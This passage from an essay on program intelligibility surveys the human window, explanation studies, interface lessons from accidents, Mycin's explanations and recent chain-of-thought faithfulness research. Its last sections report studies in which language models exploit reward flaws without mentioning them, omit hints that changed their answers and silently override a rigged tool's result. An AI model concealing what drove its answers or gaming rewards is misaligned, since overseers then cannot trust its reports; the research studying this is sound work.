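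Van Emden and Vellino's argument assumes a market with computers at every price down to almost nothing. They acknowledge that no such market exists. Even the cheapest real computer has enough power and memory for the endings people have studied. They also reasoned about the shapes of the curves without measuring the four programs. They counted the cost of the hardware but not the cost of paying an expert to find useful goals, which might well be larger.

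Even if all this is true, a program in the middle of the scale is not necessarily intelligible. Storing earlier results and compressing a table, the two methods that give the curve its shape, both produce programs in the middle without adding any human concepts. A compressed table may be harder to read than the original. The argument shows that a program in the human window need not be expensive, but not that designers trying to save money will end up there.

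Van Emden and Vellino cited an estimate that full chess has 10⁵⁰ legal positions, far too many to store in a table. A complete search is also impossible, so every strong chess program must lie between these extremes. Yet they did not think Deep Fritz, a program of grandmaster strength, could give a grandmaster reasons for preferring its move. They thought a program that could do so would have to be written to work inside the human window.

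Van Emden and Vellino made a similar calculation about conversation, in reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following instructions, and they simplified this to looking up replies in a library. If a question and its context run to 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,024, there are 1,024⁵⁰, or 2⁵⁰⁰, possible sequences. English is predictable enough that people can compress text to about a quarter of its length. To allow for this, they divided the number of sequences by four, but they should have divided the exponent by four, which gives 2¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷. That is still far too many entries to store, so their conclusion that no real machine could converse this way still holds.

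### Testing whether people understand

These arguments rely on judgements about what a person would find intelligible. In 1988 Michie proposed a way to test intelligibility, with three standards for programs that learn from examples. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong standard if it also outputs what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. To meet the ultra-strong standard, it must teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the same data on their own.

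The strong standard requires only that the program produce rules, and chess experts have struggled to read some machine-produced rules. The ultra-strong standard makes understanding measurable. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point and recommends the standard as a goal for AI systems that do research.

The first documented attempt to meet it was *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues. They based their measure on school comprehension tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. They defined a program's comprehensibility for a group of people as the average accuracy with which members of the group, "after brief study and without further sight" of the program, can use it to classify new cases drawn at random from its subject matter.

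Without the ban on looking back, a printed copy of Thompson's table would count as perfectly comprehensible, because anyone could look up the right move. The definition also makes comprehensibility relative to a group, so a program may be comprehensible to computer scientists but not to doctors.

In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog studied four short programs. Each defined a family relation (grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent or ancestor) under the name "p". Some students saw the familiar words "father" and "mother" in the rules and ordinary names in the family tree. Others saw the same rules with meaningless labels such as "q1". Some versions included an extra concept, equivalent to "parent", which shortened most of the programs. The students answered seven questions about each program, such as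 whether the relation held between two people. The researchers did not fully follow their own definition, because they showed the program again with the first question.

Students scored higher on all four programs when the program used familiar words than when an otherwise identical version used meaningless labels. The difference was about one and a half questions out of seven for "grandfather", but it was not statistically significant by the usual standard for the other three. The extra concept did not help in general. It may have helped with "great-grandparent", which needs eight rules without it, but only among students who saw meaningless labels and had not yet tried to name the relation.

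Students who correctly named a relation answered more questions about it correctly. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of seven, against 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. This fits Michie and Johnston's view that a person must recognize the program's concepts, but it does not show that recognition caused the better scores, since a student who understood the program would find both tasks easier. Scores were lowest for "ancestor", even though its program was short. Its definition refers to itself, because an ancestor is either a parent or a parent of an ancestor. The result again suggests that length is a poor guide to difficulty, though tiredness may also have lowered the scores, since "ancestor" always came last.

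The second experiment tested the ultra-strong standard. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about invented chemicals. Two substances were "exothermic" if a chain of two reactions, each of either type, led from one to the other. A program called Metagol learned four rules for this relation from examples. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

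Of 43 students, 22 first tried to find the rule themselves from the same examples. Thirteen of them wrote something down, and one got it right. Without that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of seven on the test. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on an equivalent test. The other 21 students saw the rules without trying to find them first, and averaged 4.33. The two groups' scores after seeing the rules did not differ significantly, so the improvement probably did not come mainly from practice.

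The improvement is large and meets Michie's standard, but it shows only that students could apply the rules. The chemistry was invented, so they learned which pairs of substances to call exothermic but could not learn why such a pair would release heat. In van Emden and Vellino's terms, the test is a better measure of whether people can carry out a program than of whether they understand it. The students also knew Prolog and the rules were few, so the result is weak evidence about longer explanations or people without that training.

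### When an explanation makes people worse

Lun Ai, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, is the first author of three later studies that used the same approach. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether a correct explanation could do harm. They measured its effect by subtracting the average accuracy of people who learned from examples alone from the average accuracy of people who also saw the explanation:

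effect = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation.

They proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first concerns how much a learner has to take in. A learner who wants to write down a rule chooses one of *m* templates, then fills in the conclusion and up to *j* conditions from *p* available concepts. That gives *m* × *p*^(1+*j*) possible rules. If everyone in a group can take in at most *n* rules, the largest set of possibilities they can search is

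*B* = *m*ⁿ × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*).

Ai and colleagues predicted that an explanation would do harm if it belonged to a larger set than this. The second limit is on the work of applying the explanation, which they estimated by counting the symbols a person would handle at each step. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as ten symbols, one for the board and one for each square. They predicted no benefit if applying the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem with the minimum knowledge needed. The two limits correspond roughly to memory and calculation on Michie's scale.

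The researchers first tried ordinary noughts and crosses with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and people recruited online, and found no consistent effect. They thought the adults knew the game too well and the explanations overwhelmed the children. They then disguised it as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. The lines of three are the same as in noughts and crosses, but players are less likely to notice the similarity.

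A learning program worked out winning strategies using the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. For example, a player can win in two moves by creating two pairs while the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one. All participants learned what a pair was. Some then practised with examples alone, while others also saw explanations in words and pictures that the researchers had translated from the program's rules.

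The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose scores before training were close to average. The results depended on how far away the win was:

| Position | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Better scores than with examples alone |
| Win in three moves | Scores fell after training |

The researchers had predicted this pattern. A win in one move is already easy to see, so an explanation saves no work. For a win in two, the idea of two pairs is short and saves the player from checking every reply. The strategy for winning in three took seven rules, and the researchers concluded that people had learned only part of it. With four templates, two concepts and up to two conditions, each rule has 32 possible versions, so there are about a thousand possible strategies with two rules, a million with four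 and 34 billion with seven.

The harmful result is important because the explanation was correct and used a concept the learners knew, but it is weaker evidence for the formula. Ai and colleagues estimated from written answers in the same study that people could take in two rules, or four for some university students. They then used those limits to explain why seven rules were too many. A stronger test would set the limit with one group and predict the results of another. The only strategy that exceeded the limit was also the one for the hardest positions. Among the students, the study compared seven people with explanations to two without, and any harm was not statistically significant.

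### Teaching people to follow more

The limit also depends on what people have already learned. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background merge sort, an efficient way to order items by repeatedly merging short ordered lists into longer ones. People who learned to merge before they learned to sort did better at sorting than those who learned in the opposite order, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a large problem into smaller ones. Those who also saw explanations of merging adapted their strategies and performed better.

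The Island Game formula suggests why a new concept can help even though it gives the learner more to choose from. A third concept would raise the number of possible versions of each rule from 32 to 108. But if it shortened the strategy from seven rules to four, the number of possible strategies would fall from 34 billion to about 136 million. This is probably also why Aitken's shortcut is easy to follow for someone who knows some arithmetic but useless to anyone else.

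In these experiments, experts had turned the machine's rules into readable explanations by hand or with fixed templates. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate that step with language models. They wanted to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test divides the possible locations of the fault in half. With eight equally likely locations, a test that separates four from four gives one bit of information, compared with about 0.54 bits for a test that separates one from seven.

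A learning program first worked out rules for choosing tests. Some language models then interpreted the rules, and others turned the interpretations into plain explanations. Three models, two of which had also written explanations, scored the results and rated them above the handmade explanations from earlier studies. The researchers then checked the top-scoring quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons. For one lesson, they found that other high-scoring explanations made the critical mistake of ignoring the circuit's structure.

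Participants learned from examples alone, from examples with the language models' explanations, or from examples with short explanations by an expert. They then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works well for all three tasks. The language models' explanations gave no advantage over examples alone. The expert's short explanations helped only people who had started with higher scores.

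Ai and colleagues call these results exploratory. The models were from early 2025 or before, so newer ones might write more useful explanations. The scoring is a more lasting problem, because explanations that the judges rated highly did not help people learn. The judges were told to reward depth and detail as well as clarity, and extra detail may be what makes an explanation too hard for a learner to follow.

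The result for the expert's explanations also suggests that no single explanation will suit everyone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that a system model what each person already knows and adapt its teaching to match. In the circuit trial, such a system might have given the people who started out weaker an easier lesson first, as in the sorting experiment, but the trial did not test this.

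## What a better front end can and cannot repair

A new front end can change how people see and handle a program without changing the program's method. Designers can also add an explanation layer, which gives reasons for what the program did but needs a front end to display them. A chess program that draws the board clearly and lets the player take back a move has a good front end. It has an explanation layer only if another component explains why its moves are good.

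### What a display can show

Michie and Johnston accepted that front-end tools may help, such as interactive diagnostics and trace routines, which print each instruction as the computer carries it out. But they thought that some computations have a structure nobody can explain, however well a designer presents it, and that no display can show a structure the computation lacks.

A display cannot supply reasons that the machine lacks, such as the goals missing from Thompson's table, but it can calculate other useful things from what the table does contain. Thompson could have added a counter that played out the table's moves from the current position and showed how many moves the queen's side still needed. If Berliner had made a move and seen the counter go from 20 up to 23, he would have known at once that the move was a mistake. He still would not have known why, but he could have learned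 which moves to avoid.

The counter would be less useful to the two supervisors in Michie and Johnston's thought experiment, who have to decide whether an odd decision is a malfunction. If the table is wrong, a counter that relies on it will be wrong too, so they need a second source of information that does not depend on the table.

### The evidence from accidents

Most of the accidents that open Michie and Johnston's chapter are better evidence for improving front ends than for rebuilding computations. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a stuck valve shut off a supply of cooling water and the reactor core began to overheat. A relief valve then stuck open and let out radioactive water and steam. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes. President Carter's commission of inquiry concluded that the operators, through confusion, had turned an incident into a serious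 accident. Another inquiry, under Thomas Malone, found that the operators had faced so many displays, warning lights and print-outs that they could not identify a fault or work out what to do about it.

The commission heard that at least 52 alarms had always been lit in the control room, so one more did not mean much. Some instruments were out of calibration, and a tag hanging on the panel covered an indicator. The light for the relief valve went out when the control system signalled the valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it stayed open for more than two hours. A light connected to a sensor on the valve itself would have shown them that it was still open.

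None of these faults involved a computer whose reasoning people could not follow. Michie and Johnston drew the lesson that designers must present information to suit human eyes and minds. This is good advice about front ends, but the accident does not support their further claim that the computation has to change.

A new panel alone would not solve the alarm problem, because someone or something would still have to work out which of a hundred alarms have the same cause. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge recommended some form of alarm analysis for large plants, since a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. A separate program could do this analysis without changing how the plant's controls work. Managers could have fixed other faults at any time without new technology, by having the instruments recalibrated and the tag moved.

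The steel mill in the same chapter better supports Michie and Johnston's argument. In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed a highly automated mill at IJmuiden, near Amsterdam, and output fell. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation blamed the interface between the machine and its operators. The operators did not fully understand the control theory behind the computer's programs, so they waited until something was clearly going wrong, then intervened too late. Sometimes they left the controls unmanned. The designers had also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators could not see the strip they were rolling.

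The consultants wanted to put the operators in closer touch with the process and to give them displays that would help them understand the automation's decisions as well as the state of the process. A window or a camera would let the operators see the enclosed steel. Showing decisions is harder, but it may not require a new method of control. Many industrial controllers compare a measurement with a target and act on the difference. If the mill's did so, a display could show that the strip was a tenth of a millimetre too thick and that the computer was moving the rollers closer together to correct it. An operator would understand both facts. The case therefore supports Michie and Johnston's view that operators need to understand a machine's decisions, but it doesn't show that the mill needed a different computation. The evidence is also thin, because Michie and Johnston relied on a summary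 in *New Scientist* and gave no figures for the lost output.

Their last example is three false warnings of a Soviet missile attack that the American air defence command sent out within eight months in 1979 and 1980. The first came from an exercise tape that an operator loaded by mistake, the second from the failure of a single chip, and the third apparently from a deliberate attempt to reproduce that failure. Staff cancelled all three within minutes. Without making the machine think like a person, designers might have prevented the first alert by keeping a label on exercise data all the way to the screen, and the second by adding an independent check on the signal.

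### Norman's case for better feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), traced many such problems to a gap between the designer's model of a system and the user's. The designer knows how the system should work, but the user has to infer it from the system image, Norman's term for the information available from the system itself, its surroundings and its instructions. Designers have to make the system image good enough for users to correct their own misunderstandings, because the designers are not there to do it.

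Frieder Nake (1984) argued in *Human-Machine Interface* that when people use an interactive program, what they call communication with the computer is really communication with its programmers, who wrote the questions in advance and stored the answers or the rules for producing them. If he is right, a front end of this kind works well only in situations that its programmers foresaw.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed poor feedback for aviation accidents that people often attributed to automation taking control away from the crew. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, which would have made the plane turn to the right. The autopilot compensated until it could do no more. The plane then rolled and dived 31,500 feet (about 9,600 metres) before the crew recovered it. The crew needed to know that the autopilot's corrections were growing,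 but not how it calculated them.

Norman imagined a captain who hands the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The officer would probably remark that he was having to correct more and more, and wonder why. The captain cannot see into the officer's mind any more than into the autopilot, but the remark would be enough to make him look for a fault. In a similar case on another flight, the second officer mentioned that one fuel tank was emptying although he was feeding the engines from a different one. The crew then found a large leak that the autopilot had been compensating for without warning.

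Norman described a 1979 crash on Cape Cod to show that automation was not essential to the problem. The captain was flying the plane himself when he became incapacitated during the approach. His first officer did not realize this because the captain rarely answered him anyway.

Displaying more information does not guarantee that people will notice it. In the plane with the fuel leak, the autopilot had turned the control wheel to one side, in full view of the crew. Norman later took part in an informal simulator re-enactment, and the second officer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the accident report. This was only one trial, but it suggests why Norman wanted a system that would comment on a problem as a colleague would.

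An engineer could easily program a warning for this fault, such as one that sounds when the autopilot's correction exceeds its starting value by a set amount. Norman admitted that nobody knew how to do the same for faults in general. To detect that fuel is leaving the wrong tank, a system needs knowledge of the aircraft's parts and a way to work out what the control settings imply. It also has to keep the crew informed without annoying them. Norman therefore thought that current automation was at the worst possible level of intelligence, and that designers should make it either less or more intelligent.

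This brings him closer to Michie and Johnston than his emphasis on feedback suggests, because a monitor that reasons about tanks and pumps has to use human concepts. But the monitor can be separate from the autopilot, which can fly the plane as before. A language model could now supply the spoken comments, though fluent comments would help the crew only if they were accurate.

A separate monitor may not be enough when an operator has to check the details of a computer's decisions. In that case, Bainbridge wrote, the computer must use methods and criteria that the operator can follow, and work at a speed the operator can keep up with, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the steps to find where the disagreement begins. Bainbridge reached this conclusion a year before Michie and Johnston's book made the same argument, but limited it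 to cases where someone has to check the details.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could do such checking while a process was running, because a computer can consider more factors and work faster. Operators can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable, and they have little basis for that judgement if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. A more intelligible method would help an engineer review a decision afterwards, but an operator with seconds to act may not have time to use it.

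### When people can do without understanding

People use calculators every day without knowing how they work, and Michie and Johnston exempted simple tasks like these from their demand. This is safe partly because the task is simple, but also because the same keys give the same result every time and errors are often easy to spot. A user who knows that 48 × 52 is close to 50 × 50, or 2,500, can tell that 24,960 is wrong. The user can also easily recover by clearing the screen and starting again.

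Cars meet the same conditions fairly well. Nake argued that a car's function is simple and that the driver can change or stop what it is doing at any time, so the driver has complete control apart from operating errors and outside influences. A computer, by contrast, will surprise anyone except a programmer who knows the system, and it can surprise even that programmer. Thompson could not explain the moves of the chess program he wrote.

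Designers have to plan for failures to be visible. Engineers often want a system to degrade gracefully, so that its performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. Bainbridge thought this was a bad aim for automatic systems because it hides the fault, and wrote that they "should fail obviously". The China Airlines autopilot hid a fault instead.

Recovery depends on what happens when the machine stops. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Pilots cannot shut down a plane in the air, so they or the automation must stabilize it. Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to respond, and for these she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

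A machine can also become harder to supervise safely as it gets more reliable. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Operators who seldom take control also lose the skill to do it well. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman wrote that automation is most dangerous when it does most of the task, because the people supervising it become complacent. So although drivers can safely ignore how the engine works, they may be in danger when the car does nearly all the driving and needs them only in emergencies.

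An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as editing files or sending messages, and choose its own next step. Suppose a small company asks one to go through a year's invoices, correct any errors and write to customers who owe money. This task is much less stable than a calculator's, because the agent decides along the way what the job involves and might do it differently a second time. Failure may also be hard to see, because if the agent misreads a currency early on, its totals and letters may agree with each other and still be wrong. Even if the company restores its accounts from a copy, it cannot take back letters that customers have already read.

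Longer tasks make this worse. If each step had a 99 percent chance of being right and errors were independent, the agent would complete a 100-step task without error only about 37 percent of the time. Real agents may catch some of their own mistakes, so this figure is only an illustration.

A better front end can show every changed invoice beside the original, hold the letters until someone approves them, and have the agent work on a copy of the accounts. This makes errors easier to see and reverse without changing the model.

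Better front ends still depend on somebody paying attention. Bainbridge pointed out that companies sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone who has to approve 200 letters in a row may similarly approve them without noticing what they say. Checking a random sample is less tiring, but if 5 percent of the letters are wrong, a sample of 20 will contain no wrong letters about 36 percent of the time.

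The display can show that the agent decided not to pursue a particular customer, but not whether the agent had a good reason. If the invoices do not make this clear, the company needs an explanation or an independent check to tell a sensible exception from a mistake.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, known limitations and human oversight.

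Article 86 lets people ask an organisation to explain a decision that it based on the output of a high-risk system. The right covers most of the kinds of high-risk system that the Act lists. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

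Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates, given in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The postponement covers Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it is less clear whether the postponement covers it.

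Article 13 applies to the design of the system, so instructions alone may not satisfy it, but neither it nor Article 86 requires a computation that resembles human thought. If a lender cannot interpret a credit score however the screen presents it, the developer has to change something else, but the Act does not specify whether that should be an explanation layer or the computation. Under Article 86, a bank that refuses a loan might have to tell the applicant that the score counted heavily against them and that missed payments were the main element of the decision. That explanation is useful to them only if the missed payments did affect the result.

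## Whether a separate explanation layer can say why a system did what it did

A bank that tells an applicant they were refused because of missed payments may be wrong about its own system. Suppose the credit score depends mostly on postcode, and people in low-scoring postcodes also tend to have missed payments. An explanation layer that compared refused applicants with accepted ones would probably give missed payments as the reason. The applicant would easily believe this, and might pay every bill on time for a year without raising the score.

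An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the output. People can't reliably tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one by reading it, because both usually sound right. If a bank's system attributes a credit score to missed payments, the bank would have to run the score again with those payments removed from the record to check. If the score stayed the same, the explanation was probably unfaithful.

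The only complete explanation is a full trace of the computation, which for most programs falls far outside the human window, so we can't require a faithful explanation to be complete. It can omit how the program stored the postcode, but if it omitted the postcode itself, the applicant would be wrong about what would change the result.

### Mycin's answers to "why?"

This problem was easier for expert systems, because they took few enough steps for a person to read. One of them, Mycin, asked a doctor questions about a patient with an infection and then recommended drugs. Instead of answering a question, the doctor could type WHY.

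*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which Mycin asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital and the user types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help it work out the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established about the organism, such as its rod shape, and then prints the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale that ends at 1) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. If the user types WHY again, the program gives the next goal, which is to identify the organism. The user can also type HOW to ask where a fact came from. For one laboratory result, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

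To explain its reasoning, Mycin kept a record of its goals and rules in the form of a tree. The WHY command moved one step up the tree and HOW moved one step down. The programmers had built the rules from about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a sentence. The explanations were faithful because Mycin printed the rules it was using, and they were short because the user saw one step at a time.

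Scott and colleagues thought it was enough for such a program and a human expert to use similar knowledge and reach similar answers. They did not think the program had to imitate human reasoning, which Michie and Johnston required at their most demanding.

When Clancey tried to teach medical students with Mycin's rules, he found that its explanations lacked the reasons behind the rules. His main example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but Mycin had no record of this and could only repeat the rule. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for example when the infection might kill the child and stained teeth matter less.

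The rules also lacked a strategy. In one consultation, Mycin asks about surgery, then crowded living conditions, then alcohol, and a few questions later about burns. Mycin tried the relevant rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so a student looking for a plan behind the questions would not find one.

In other places the order did have a purpose, but nobody had written the purpose down. The rule about alcoholism first checks that the patient is over 17. This check is there so that the program will not ask whether a child drinks, but it looks just like medical evidence.

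An explanation can be faithful and still fail to answer the user's question. Someone who asks why Mycin listed a certain organism as a possible cause of an infection may want to know which rule it used, why that rule is correct, or why it tried that rule first. Mycin could answer only the first of these questions.

### What Neomycin changed

Clancey and a colleague supplied the missing strategy by reorganising Mycin's knowledge into a new system called Neomycin. They arranged the diseases in a hierarchy and labelled the links between them, for example as common or unusual causes. They wrote separate rules of procedure that mention no particular disease, such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When bacterial meningitis is a possible diagnosis, Neomycin looks up the organisms labelled "unusual causes" and investigates each in turn. Before it asks about a low white blood cell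 count, it asks whether the patient's defences are weak for any reason, as a doctor would.

Neomycin could state its strategy faithfully because it followed that strategy. Michie and Johnston wanted this remedy because it changed the computation and not just the explanation. It also took a lot of work, because Clancey needed many hours with the people who originally wrote the rules to find out what they had meant.

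Clancey treated the medical reasons for the rules differently. Doctors often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had taken. He thought experts use causal knowledge mainly to make sense of a strange case or to check a diagnosis they have already made. A program that worked through the causes every time would be inefficient.

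For these reasons, he described a program that left Mycin's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis unchanged and related each one to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. To explain why alcoholism suggests a certain organism, the program printed that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible. Mycin had used none of this in its diagnosis. The program was an explanation layer, and a doctor could check its explanations in a textbook.

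In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later called such explanations "post-hoc design rationales". He said they help people understand why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it, but do not prove that the rule is correct.

An explanation of this sort can help even if it is false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which reminded them that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Researchers have since discredited the explanation, but the sign is still valid. A student can safely use the explanation to remember the sign, but may go wrong by using it to reason about a new case.

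### Reconstructing the reasons afterwards

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, turned the separate explanation layer into a general method. They objected that most explanations were little more than a trace of the program's steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. Their program, Rex, left the expert system unchanged. After the system reached a conclusion, Rex worked out a separate line of reasoning from the data to that conclusion, and could use knowledge that the expert system did not have.

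Their example was a concrete dam under too much load. The pipes in its foundation are broken, water drains slowly, the pressure underneath is high and the dam is sliding downstream. An expert system might go through many small rules before finding a cause. Rex instead gives a causal story: water has washed soil from under the dam, which broke the pipes, slowed the drainage, raised the pressure and made the dam slide. An engineer can follow this easily and send someone to look for the missing soil.

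Wick and Thompson defended a separate explanation layer by arguing that a good explanation often has to reorganise the original reasoning and add to it. A user deciding whether to believe the conclusion does not need to know the order in which the program tried its rules.

This works well when the conclusion is right for good reasons. But suppose the expert system had a faulty rule that blamed erosion for every problem. Erosion is the cause in this case, so Rex would produce the same convincing story and nobody would notice the faulty rule. With a different dam, Rex might fail to connect the data to erosion, which would be a useful warning, or it might find a plausible but false connection. An engineer looking for the faulty rule needs the trace.

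People reconstruct their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

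In another experiment, students memorized pairs of words and later had to name a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them about twice as likely to say Tide. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their own behavior from general ideas about what causes what, without observing their own thinking. Their evidence was that people who had only read about an experiment tended to give the same explanations as those who had taken part. On this account, an explanation can still be correct, but only if the real cause is one that people would expect.

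This is a problem for anyone who thinks people can talk only if they know how their own minds work. The shoppers could still discuss stockings. If one praised the knit, another could feel the fabric and disagree. But an employer who wanted to know whether a manager's hiring decisions were fair would do better to compare the decisions themselves than to rely on the manager's account. We should be at least as careful with a machine that learned to give reasons from human writing, because it may have learned the reasons people usually give without learning to act as they do.

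### How a language model adds 36 and 59

The AI company Anthropic found a clear case of this in its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), its researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with components that respond to recognisable patterns, such as a number ending in 6, and then worked out which components affected which others.

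Researchers found that the model computes the sum along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, at around 92. The other computes only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described using the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Neither path carries a 1, so the model did not get the answer this way. The explanation is still a good reason to accept 95, because a user can check the sum with it.

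The difference matters for predicting the model's mistakes. The school method suggests that it might forget to carry, while the two paths suggest that it will go wrong when its estimate is off by more than about five, because a different number ending in 5 would then be closer to the estimate.

This evidence comes from a substitute for the network that only approximates it, and the researchers said their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case is unusually clear because arithmetic is simple.

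*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a similar case. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a software tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool disagreed. By tracing the network, the researchers found that the model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this answer outweighed the tool's result. A user who checked the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, and only the tool's log would have shown that the answer did not come from the tool.

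### Testing what models write before they answer

The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and could be part of the computation, and researchers have tested whether it is.

One way to test a model's explanation is to plant a cause and check whether the explanation includes it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned it. Chains of thought from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and those from R1, a model from the Chinese company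 DeepSeek, did so in 39 percent. Both models' chains of thought mentioned it less often on harder questions. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in six settings, each with a flaw that let the models earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

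Models can be unfaithful even without planted hints, which are somewhat artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. If it gives different reasoning for each answer, at least one explanation probably has little to do with how it chose the answer. The paper reports that models which reason before answering are generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

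Another method is to interfere with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers have cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model probably did not need what it wrote. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which the answers often stayed the same. It also reports the criticism that these tests compare outputs, so they measure whether the model is consistent and do not directly measure how it works inside.

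The low rates also depend on the task. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, as a person can copy an answer without doing any working, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the steps. The testing organisation METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the chain of thought is much more informative when the model needs to write out its steps. If this is right, a user can trust the steps of a difficult proof more than the reasons a model gives for an opinion.

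Even a faithful chain of thought may not reach the user, because many products show only the final answer. *Lie to Me* cites work suggesting that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies the same divergence in models that anyone can download.

The problem can still occur in newer models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without the formula it always gave an odd number. The researchers warn that this result depends on small details of the prompt, and they could not reproduce it in the public version of the model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often such omissions happen.

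### Putting activations into words

A model's own account of its behavior may leave out the real cause, but another model might be able to find that cause in the activations. Several research groups have trained language models to do this, creating an explanation layer that directly reads at least part of the computation.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a series of stages, called layers, and represents the token at each stage as a list of several thousand numbers. These layers are unrelated to an explanation layer.

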